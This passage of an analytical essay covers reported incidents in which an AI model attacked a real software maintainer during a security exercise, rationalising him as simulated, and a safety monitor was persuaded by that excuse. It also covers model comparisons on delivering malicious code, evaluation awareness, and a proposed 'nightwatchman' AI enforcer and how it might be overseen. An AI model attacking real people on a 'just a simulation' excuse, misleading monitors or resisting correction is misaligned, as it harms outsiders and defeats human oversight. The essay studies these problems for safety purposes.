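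After about four edits, the model's usual answer was that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every replay. The researchers then added a section to the summary that corrected the task's scope and included the words "DO NOT ATTACK". The model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

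Surprisingly, 16 edits did nothing here, although a single line had stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment. The edits were part of a long summary, and the model's notes in that summary still listed the attack among its next steps. Anthropic's line was in the latest result the model had received, and Anthropic's experiment with reminders showed how much recency matters. The attack was also further along in AISI's case. So the two studies don't really contradict each other. Together they suggest that a fact's position can matter more than the number of times it appears.

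This gap between judgement and conduct makes it harder to vet a keeper by interviewing it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, a keeper could sincerely say that it would never seize a yard without a weapon, then do it three years into a frustrating investigation.

### How other models compared

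Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. In replays of the same incident, six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

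The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them to see how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Five of the models are from Anthropic, and the other three are OpenAI's GPT models.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
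| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A keeper with a clean record might also have held back for that reason, and the communities could then learn little from its record about what it would do once it became more capable.

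Mythos 5 also did worst in Anthropic's own simulations from September. It did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The finding that Mythos 5 did worst seems reliable, but the other models' scores vary a lot between tests. Opus 5 did severe harm in nearly a third of Anthropic's runs but attacked in almost none of AISI's. Anthropic counted a wider range of harms, and the AI that ran its tests tried to provoke them.

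### Fifteen bad arguments for one conclusion

When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. In 90% of its answers, it treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was invented, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never authorize an attack on a stranger.

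All 15 clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found pointed towards a simulation rather than a real maintainer, and that conclusion allowed the model to carry on.

This is good evidence of bias, but not quite as strong as it sounds. The maintainer was real, so a model that said so could use valid arguments, while a model that denied it had to rely on poor ones. Honest confusion could also produce errors that mostly point one way. Researchers could distinguish bias from confusion by reversing the incentive, giving the model a task that it may continue only if the target is *real*. If its bad arguments then started to favour the conclusion that the target was real, they would depend on the task rather than the evidence. Neither study reports this experiment.

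Other results from AISI make honest confusion less likely. Mythos 5 used more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also used more of them as the attack went on. The researchers had another AI judge whether the results Mythos 5 received during the attack linked the maintainer to the exercise. It found that they pointed against a link in 18 of 25 replays and towards a link in only one.

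### Lying, bias or stubborn belief

If Mythos 5 was lying, it knew its targets were real and wrote that they weren't. Some of its answers contradicted each other, so at least one can't have been an honest report, and it admitted more in private. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the model didn't try to conceal its actions. The line about a live host is also hard to explain if the model was lying, because it would only have told the model something it already knew. A lying model might still have stopped, though, because it had lost its excuse.

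A sincere but stubborn belief explains that line better. The model had apparently learned the belief from extensive practice in simulated environments, where it was correct. In Anthropic's September simulations, the model never did severe harm after stating that both the systems and the people involved were real. But a sincere belief should have weakened as contrary evidence came in, and this one grew stronger. Sincere belief also doesn't easily explain why the model attacked every time in a situation where it usually said, if asked, that a real person would suffer.

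Anthropic and AISI both favour biased reasoning as the explanation, and it fits the results best. A model that had committed to a plan, and interpreted each new fact so that the plan could continue, would recognize reality in isolation but not during the task. It would invent more excuses as it went on, and stop only when it had none left. The weakness of this explanation is that almost any mixture of admissions and denials can look like bias. It is probably right, but it can't be considered established until someone runs the test with the incentive reversed.

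Which of these was true made little difference to the outsiders, but it affects which checks would work on a keeper. The lie-detecting probes described earlier could expose only a liar. Showing the evidence to a copy that doesn't know the plan could expose a biased reasoner. If the mistake was sincere, clear information at the right moment may be enough.

A sincere belief would not have excused the conduct either. A 5% chance of breaking into a stranger's database is far too high when only an exercise is at stake, although a keeper facing a weapon that could destroy a city might have to act with more doubt than that. The mandate should specify how sure the keeper must be for each kind of intervention, and an independent reader should estimate how sure the evidence allows the keeper to be.

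### A monitor that the excuse would have persuaded

Anthropic checked whether its routine monitoring would have caught the first incident. The monitor is another Claude model that reads records of a model's actions afterwards. It flagged about 50% of the actions when the records left out Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1% when they included it, because the talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident, though its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch such behaviour reliably.

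Howe and Carroll found the same effect with a small model, but this case had real victims. Removing the reasoning does not always help, however. The same monitor would have caught the research prototype only because the prototype noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning. Its actions alone raised no alarm. The communities should therefore run a monitor both with and without the keeper's reasoning and investigate if either version flags a problem, although they would have to accept more false alarms.

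### Newer models that recognize the test

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in both studies, but the reason is unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training more exercises that rewarded it for respecting limits, including accepting that a task was impossible. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale, where 1 is the least biased, while the released model averaged about 4.1. Anthropic had left some early exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because its staff found the model more usable without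 them. It now considers that a mistake. Builders of an AI enforcer could face the same temptation, since an enforcer that often gives up is frustrating to work with.

AISI is concerned that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs through the 100 exercises. If the newer models behave well because they suspect this, their scores overstate how well they would behave elsewhere. The extra exercises in Anthropic's experiment may also have made the model better at spotting tests.

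A model that suspects it is in a simulation can distort the results in the opposite direction, because it may do things there that it would not do to real people. In 89% of its runs through the exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its results were fabricated. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident because they couldn't be confident of what its replays showed. So the method already has trouble with at least one advanced model, and a keeper would presumably be harder to fool.

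The communities could at least check whether their replays are believable. They should first replay the keeper's decision many times without edits. If the keeper seized the yard in reality but almost never does so in these replays, either the seizure was a rare choice or the keeper can tell a replay from the real situation. Edited replays would be weak evidence until the communities knew which.

They should also not accept "it was only a simulation" as a defence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because models also say this about real surroundings. A keeper trained mostly on simulated emergencies might mistake a real community for a simulated one. Its mandate could require it to treat every community as real.

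### The outside review

Anthropic built Mythos 5, and AISI ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger, so neither is a disinterested investigator. Both turned to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In September Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR wide access to its records and lets its staff share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. In October AISI said it was also sharing its transcripts with METR.

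METR does not appear to have published a review of either incident as of early December 2026. Anthropic has released a lightly edited transcript of the first incident. Outsiders can use it to check how the model explained away the evidence, but they can't replay the model's decisions without access to Mythos 5, which only some organizations have.

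## The nightwatchman proposal: an AI enforcer limited to a narrow code

In August 2026, Forethought proposed giving every inhabited star system an AI enforcer called a nightwatchman, which would enforce only a few rules but would stay strong enough to defeat everyone else there. Nobody could retrain it or stop running it, whereas Anthropic could do either with Mythos 5 once the replays had shown what was wrong.

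### From AI 2040 to every probe

Forethought took the idea from AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026 and describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China slow AI development so that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In a supplement on space, they suggest that every probe sent to settle another star system might have to carry a "nightwatchman ASI". It would stop the settlers from launching their own probes to seize resources that belong to others.

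The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. On Earth, such a state can punish offenders after they act. Forethought argues that this can't work across space, because neighbouring galaxies might learn of a conquest millions of years too late and have little reason to reverse it. It cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months. The enforcer therefore has to be present and prevent violations.

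The nightwatchmen would enforce three prohibitions everywhere:

- Nobody may violate property rights in space. Without this rule, settlers might waste whole stars' energy racing to claim resources first.
- Nobody may destroy the universe. One conceivable method is false vacuum decay, in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle it reaches. Physics may not allow this, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about 25% that a technologically mature civilization could trigger it deliberately.
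- Nobody may create astronomical suffering, many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming.

To enforce these rules, each nightwatchman would monitor industrial growth, probably including every large industrial facility, and audit how people used computers. It would make sure any new superintelligence was either aligned with it or unable to interfere. No probe could leave without a copy of it on board. Otherwise, communities could govern themselves as they wished.

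Every nightwatchman would receive updated rules if everyone voted for a new prohibition or someone discovered another way to destroy the universe. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once people had settled every star system they could reach and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Forethought admits that nobody would then be left to prevent astronomical suffering.

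That expiry date is billions of years away, so it wouldn't help a community with a complaint today. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes a more useful kind, in which major new institutions would need reauthorization after a set period. Its example is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat started under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later, and the agreements took effect four years after that. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary.

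### A code that is less narrow than it looks

Forethought suggests that, besides enforcing the three prohibitions, the nightwatchman could enforce contracts between star systems and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. Each extra job would give it more true reasons that it could use as pretexts for intervening. The *Whren* defendants made the same complaint about traffic rules.

The nightwatchman's duty to keep a decisive advantage is more worrying. A nightwatchman that closed the shipyard because its ships were fast might not need to hide this motive, since ships that could escape it would threaten its advantage. Almost anything that makes a community richer or better defended also threatens that advantage. The mandate should therefore list the specific acts that count as threats to the enforcer, such as disabling its sensors, and require the enforcer to say when it is protecting itself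 rather than enforcing a prohibition.

Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Forethought wouldn't trust any current government with such surveillance, because a government could use the same technology to find political dissidents. But it thinks people will probably be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits.

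Nobody can give such a guarantee today. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that none of the available fixes can yet be relied on. Christiano used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

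A mathematical proof would also cover only what engineers can define. They might one day prove that a nightwatchman can't fire on a ship with a valid certificate, but they can't prove that it acts only against astronomical suffering until someone defines astronomical suffering in terms that a computer can check.

### Two triggers compared

The Cyprus treaty's trigger was a breach of the settlement, but each guarantor could decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. Outsiders could check some of the nightwatchman's triggers much more fully than others. Forethought leaves most of the proposal's details open, so the answers below are inferences from its design.

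| | A probe leaves without a copy of the nightwatchman | Someone creates astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Who can observe it? | Anyone nearby can see the launch, and inspectors can check the cargo beforehand | Perhaps only the nightwatchman, if the suffering is inside computers |
| Who certifies it? | A port authority drawn from several communities | Nobody yet, because there is no agreed test for suffering in software |
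| What action does it permit? | Holding the probe, or disabling it if it has already left | Unclear, but possibly pausing, altering or erasing the program |
| What ends the action? | A working copy goes on board, or the owners cancel the launch | No obvious event, because the owners could restart the program later |

A keeper that wanted to ground a rival's ship under the first trigger would have to claim that the copy was missing, and the port's inspectors could contradict that claim the same day. But the keeper could also ground the ship by refusing to supply a copy, or by declaring that the copy on board was faulty. Leaving sealed spare copies with the port authority would be one safeguard.

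The probe rule also bans more than it needs to. Forethought concedes that very slow probes, or probes that can't replicate, would pose no threat, but nobody yet knows at what point probes become dangerous. An enforcer could exploit the rule's breadth by allowing its friends' harmless science probes while stopping similar ones launched by a critic. Launches are visible, so the communities could at least compare the probes it stopped with those it allowed.

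Forethought's own discussion of trade between galaxies gives good reason to doubt that outsiders could observe the second trigger. Forethought notes that computers running hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would plausibly look about the same from space as computers running copies of one particular person. Computers running suffering minds would presumably look the same too. An accused community could let inspectors in, but they would find running programs and have to judge whether anything in them was suffering.

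The response could also do more harm than the offence. If a program contains conscious beings, erasing it kills them and destroys the evidence. A mandate could limit the keeper to pausing the program and preserving its exact state. If the accusation proved false, the beings inside could resume where they had stopped, although they would have lost time relative to everyone outside.

### Who decides what counts as torture

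A similar objection arises in AI 2040. Its epilogue, in which people divide up the resources of space, includes rules against slavery and torture. The space supplement acknowledges that advanced AI might need considerable reflection to work out the precise bounds of these rules. The open questions include what counts as a negative experience, and whether such an experience might be excusable if it is necessary for a strongly positive life.

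In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that an AI able to answer such questions could probably solve most other philosophical problems too, and that the plan didn't seem to explain how AIs would become so good at philosophy. One of the scenario's authors agreed that this might be very difficult and not happen by default, but still thought people should mostly hand such questions to AIs by then. Another commenter called the two rules poorly defined and nowhere near sufficient.

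Detecting a pretext depends mostly on who answers these questions, and when. If the keeper decides what counts as torture in each case, it can fit the definition to what it is already inclined to do, perhaps without realizing it. A separate group of people and AIs could write the definition before any keeper leaves and publish worked examples of what counts as torture and what doesn't.

Some cases would still be borderline, such as a community simulating a war whose conscious soldiers had all agreed beforehand to fight in it. A keeper could call this torture if it distrusted the community, or a dangerous sport if it was friendlier, without clearly misreading the code in either case. Such cases should go to an outside body, and the keeper should act alone only when a case closely matches a published example.

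### The case against narrow triggers

A trigger that outsiders can check will probably miss some unforeseen dangers. Forethought also warns that if the code is too minimal, rogue actors will find loopholes in it. For instance, if slow probes were exempt, settlers could send out a slow asteroid and build fast probes on it later. They could also load a genuine copy of the nightwatchman and give it no power.

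Better drafting can close some of these gaps. For example, the rule could require a copy that is switched on and able to control the ship. But the keeper also has to interpret each phrase added to the rule.

Forethought proposes updating the code when unforeseen dangers emerge. It expects few such updates, because people will probably have learned which catastrophes are physically possible before they leave the solar system. If they discover a new danger after that, an update sent from Earth would take more than two million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will stop receiving messages at all.

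The alternative is to let the keeper act against any grave danger, listed or not, but that mandate would be as easy to stretch as the Libyan one. A compromise would allow the keeper to respond to an unlisted danger only with a short, reversible hold. For example, it could stop a suspicious experiment for 30 days, and only an outside body could extend the hold. The mandate would also have to limit how often the keeper could do this to the same community, or the keeper could impose one hold after another. A temporary hold wouldn't contain every danger, so the communities would have to accept some risk in return for an enforcer they can check.

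AI 2040's treaty for Earth has provoked a similar argument. Under the treaty, nations prohibit a way of training AI if a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, generally agree that it is unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a real agreement is supposed to limit what the strong can demand. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even handling disputes case by case would be a significant improvement. That is a fair answer for governments that can retaliate against one another, but a much weaker one for communities under a nightwatchman, because the nightwatchman would hold nearly all the bargaining power.

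### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A keeper might close a physics laboratory and announce that the staff were close to triggering vacuum decay. It couldn't publish its evidence without teaching others how to do it. Forethought wants every nightwatchman to learn of any new way to destroy the universe, so the nightwatchmen might share a list of forbidden experiments that the communities could not safely read. The secrecy would be justified, but it would also make a pretext easy to hide.

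Forethought mentions proposals for "structured transparency", which aim to let people check a particular fact without seeing everything else. For the laboratory, this could take the form of a sealed review:

1. Before acting, the keeper publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its evidence. This is a short code that reveals practically nothing about the file but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
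2. Reviewers read the file in isolation. They could include an AI that the communities erase afterwards, so that it can't leak what it has learned.
3. The reviewers answer a few fixed questions with yes or no. Was the experiment on the secret list? Does the evidence match the laboratory's own records? Would a milder measure have been enough?
4. The communities publish the answers, and the closure lapses if the reviewers don't support it.

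This would stop a keeper from making up evidence after a challenge, but a keeper could still forge evidence beforehand and publish its fingerprint, which is why the laboratory's own records matter. The third question is the necessity step of the proportionality test, and reviewers could often answer it without understanding much of the physics.

The first question is harder because the reviewers may not be able to follow the keeper's calculations. The communities could test the reviewers on planted forgeries, as they would test auditors on planted motives, but the keeper's own forgeries would probably be harder to spot than the planted ones.

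### Why the checks may fail together

Rost (2026), who runs an organization that studies how people might govern advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this difficulty affects several checks at once. He contends that theories of government assume the governed and their governors have roughly comparable minds, which nobody has needed to state because it has always been true.

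He uses central banks to show what depends on it. A bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and eventually replace them. They can also see whether inflation is on target, and they have their own economists. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work.

The overseers of a superintelligent governor may be unable to follow its reasoning. They then can't judge its answers to their questions, and it may find a way around any penalty. The checks weaken together because they all need overseers who can evaluate the governor independently. Rost adds that a formal power to override the governor is not enough if nobody can use it in practice.

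Rost distinguishes opacity, where people can't read a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they can read all of it and still can't follow it. Better interpretability tools could reduce opacity, but Rost expects incomprehensibility to be normal for a superintelligence, because its advantage comes from thinking in ways that humans can't.

Rost also doubts that a narrow mandate would stay narrow, even if the AI tried to follow it. Legislatures might give the AI more and more tasks because it does them well. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. And because problems overlap, it could nearly always find a link between someone else's area and its own.

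Rost himself raises the objection that a governor that is by definition beyond human understanding is bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could have passed them.

A better objection is that people can often check a result without following the reasoning behind it. A port inspector can look for a working copy on a probe without understanding how the keeper thinks, as long as the keeper can't tamper with the inspector's instruments. Rost partly allows for this by suggesting that such an AI be limited to areas where people can judge the outcomes. His argument is therefore a serious problem for the suffering trigger and a smaller one for the probe trigger.

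### What a clean result is worth

Much depends on whether checks fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the communities think there is a 10% chance that the keeper has an ulterior aim, and they have a test that catches 80% of pretexts and wrongly flags 5% of honest keepers.

Out of 1,000 keepers like this one, 100 would have an ulterior aim, and 20 of those would pass the test. Of the 900 honest keepers, 855 would pass. So 20 of the 875 keepers that pass would have an ulterior aim, and passing lowers the probability of such an aim from 10% to about 2.3%. Passing a second, equally good and independent test lowers it to about 0.5%. The tests are independent if a pretext that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

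A keeper may recognize the test and behave well because of it, a problem that already makes some results from the newest models hard to interpret. If this lowers the detection rate to 10%, 90 of the 100 dishonest keepers pass, and one clean result leaves the suspicion at about 9.5%, almost where it started.

The communities probably wouldn't know which of these situations they were in. In the middle row below, a keeper with an ulterior aim has a 50% chance of recognizing both tests and a 50% chance of recognizing neither.

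| | Suspicion after one clean result | After two |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper recognizes neither test | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| It has an even chance of recognizing both | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| It recognizes both | 9.5% | 9.1% |

In the middle row, two clean results leave ten times as much suspicion as the communities would calculate if they assumed the tests were independent. Even five clean results would leave about 4%. The communities would learn more from a check that doesn't depend on whether the keeper knows it is being tested, such as comparing the port's launch records with the keeper's account.

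Because the nightwatchmen would be copies, 0.5% would be the chance that all of them were dishonest, rather than the share of them that were. Forethought wants them to be so reliable that the expected number of failures across all civilizations and the whole future is well below one. Tests like these can't establish anything close to that reliability.

Forethought suggests that using very different designs might reduce the danger of a shared flaw but would raise the chance that at least one design is flawed. With ten independent designs, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all ten are flawed is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed is about 5%. One flawed design might be enough to let a star system destroy everything that light from it could reach.

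### Who could act on a bad finding

If auditors find an ulterior aim before the probes leave, people can retrain the system or refuse to launch it. After launch, the nightwatchman would be strong enough to ignore them, because Forethought's design requires it to have a decisive advantage.

The designers could try to build an enforcer that always obeys a valid order to stop. Rost describes three ways this might work. The AI might sincerely value accepting correction, but the communities would doubt exactly that after a bad finding. Its architecture might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would also be too weak for the job. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the AI might decide for itself that it governs better when people can correct it, though an enforcer with an ulterior aim seems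 the least likely to decide this.

Nightwatchmen in other star systems would be little help. They would be years away at best, and they might share the same flaw. The proposal is also meant for a universe where defence is easier than attack, so they might be unable to remove the keeper even if they arrived.

Several keepers of different designs could share one star system, with no single keeper able to act alone. Rost also thinks any workable plan would probably need several AI systems that check one another. If two keepers each wrongly approved 1 intervention in 100, independently of each other, both would approve the same wrong one only once in 10,000. But if each also overlooked 1% of real dangers, they would miss about 2% when both had to agree. The mandate could instead let either keeper hold a probe or pause an experiment, and require both to agree before anyone seized or destroyed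 anything. The keepers would also have to be evenly matched, and the communities would have to watch for signs of collusion.

Most of the checking would therefore have to happen before launch. Forethought already suggests that people may need to delay the probes until they have reflected enough on the nightwatchman's design and rules, and auditors could use that time for their checks. But a keeper can pass every test before launch and change afterwards, through a bad update or its own experience. If auditors discovered the change a thousand years later, they could warn settlers who had not yet left, but the communities already under that keeper could not remove it.
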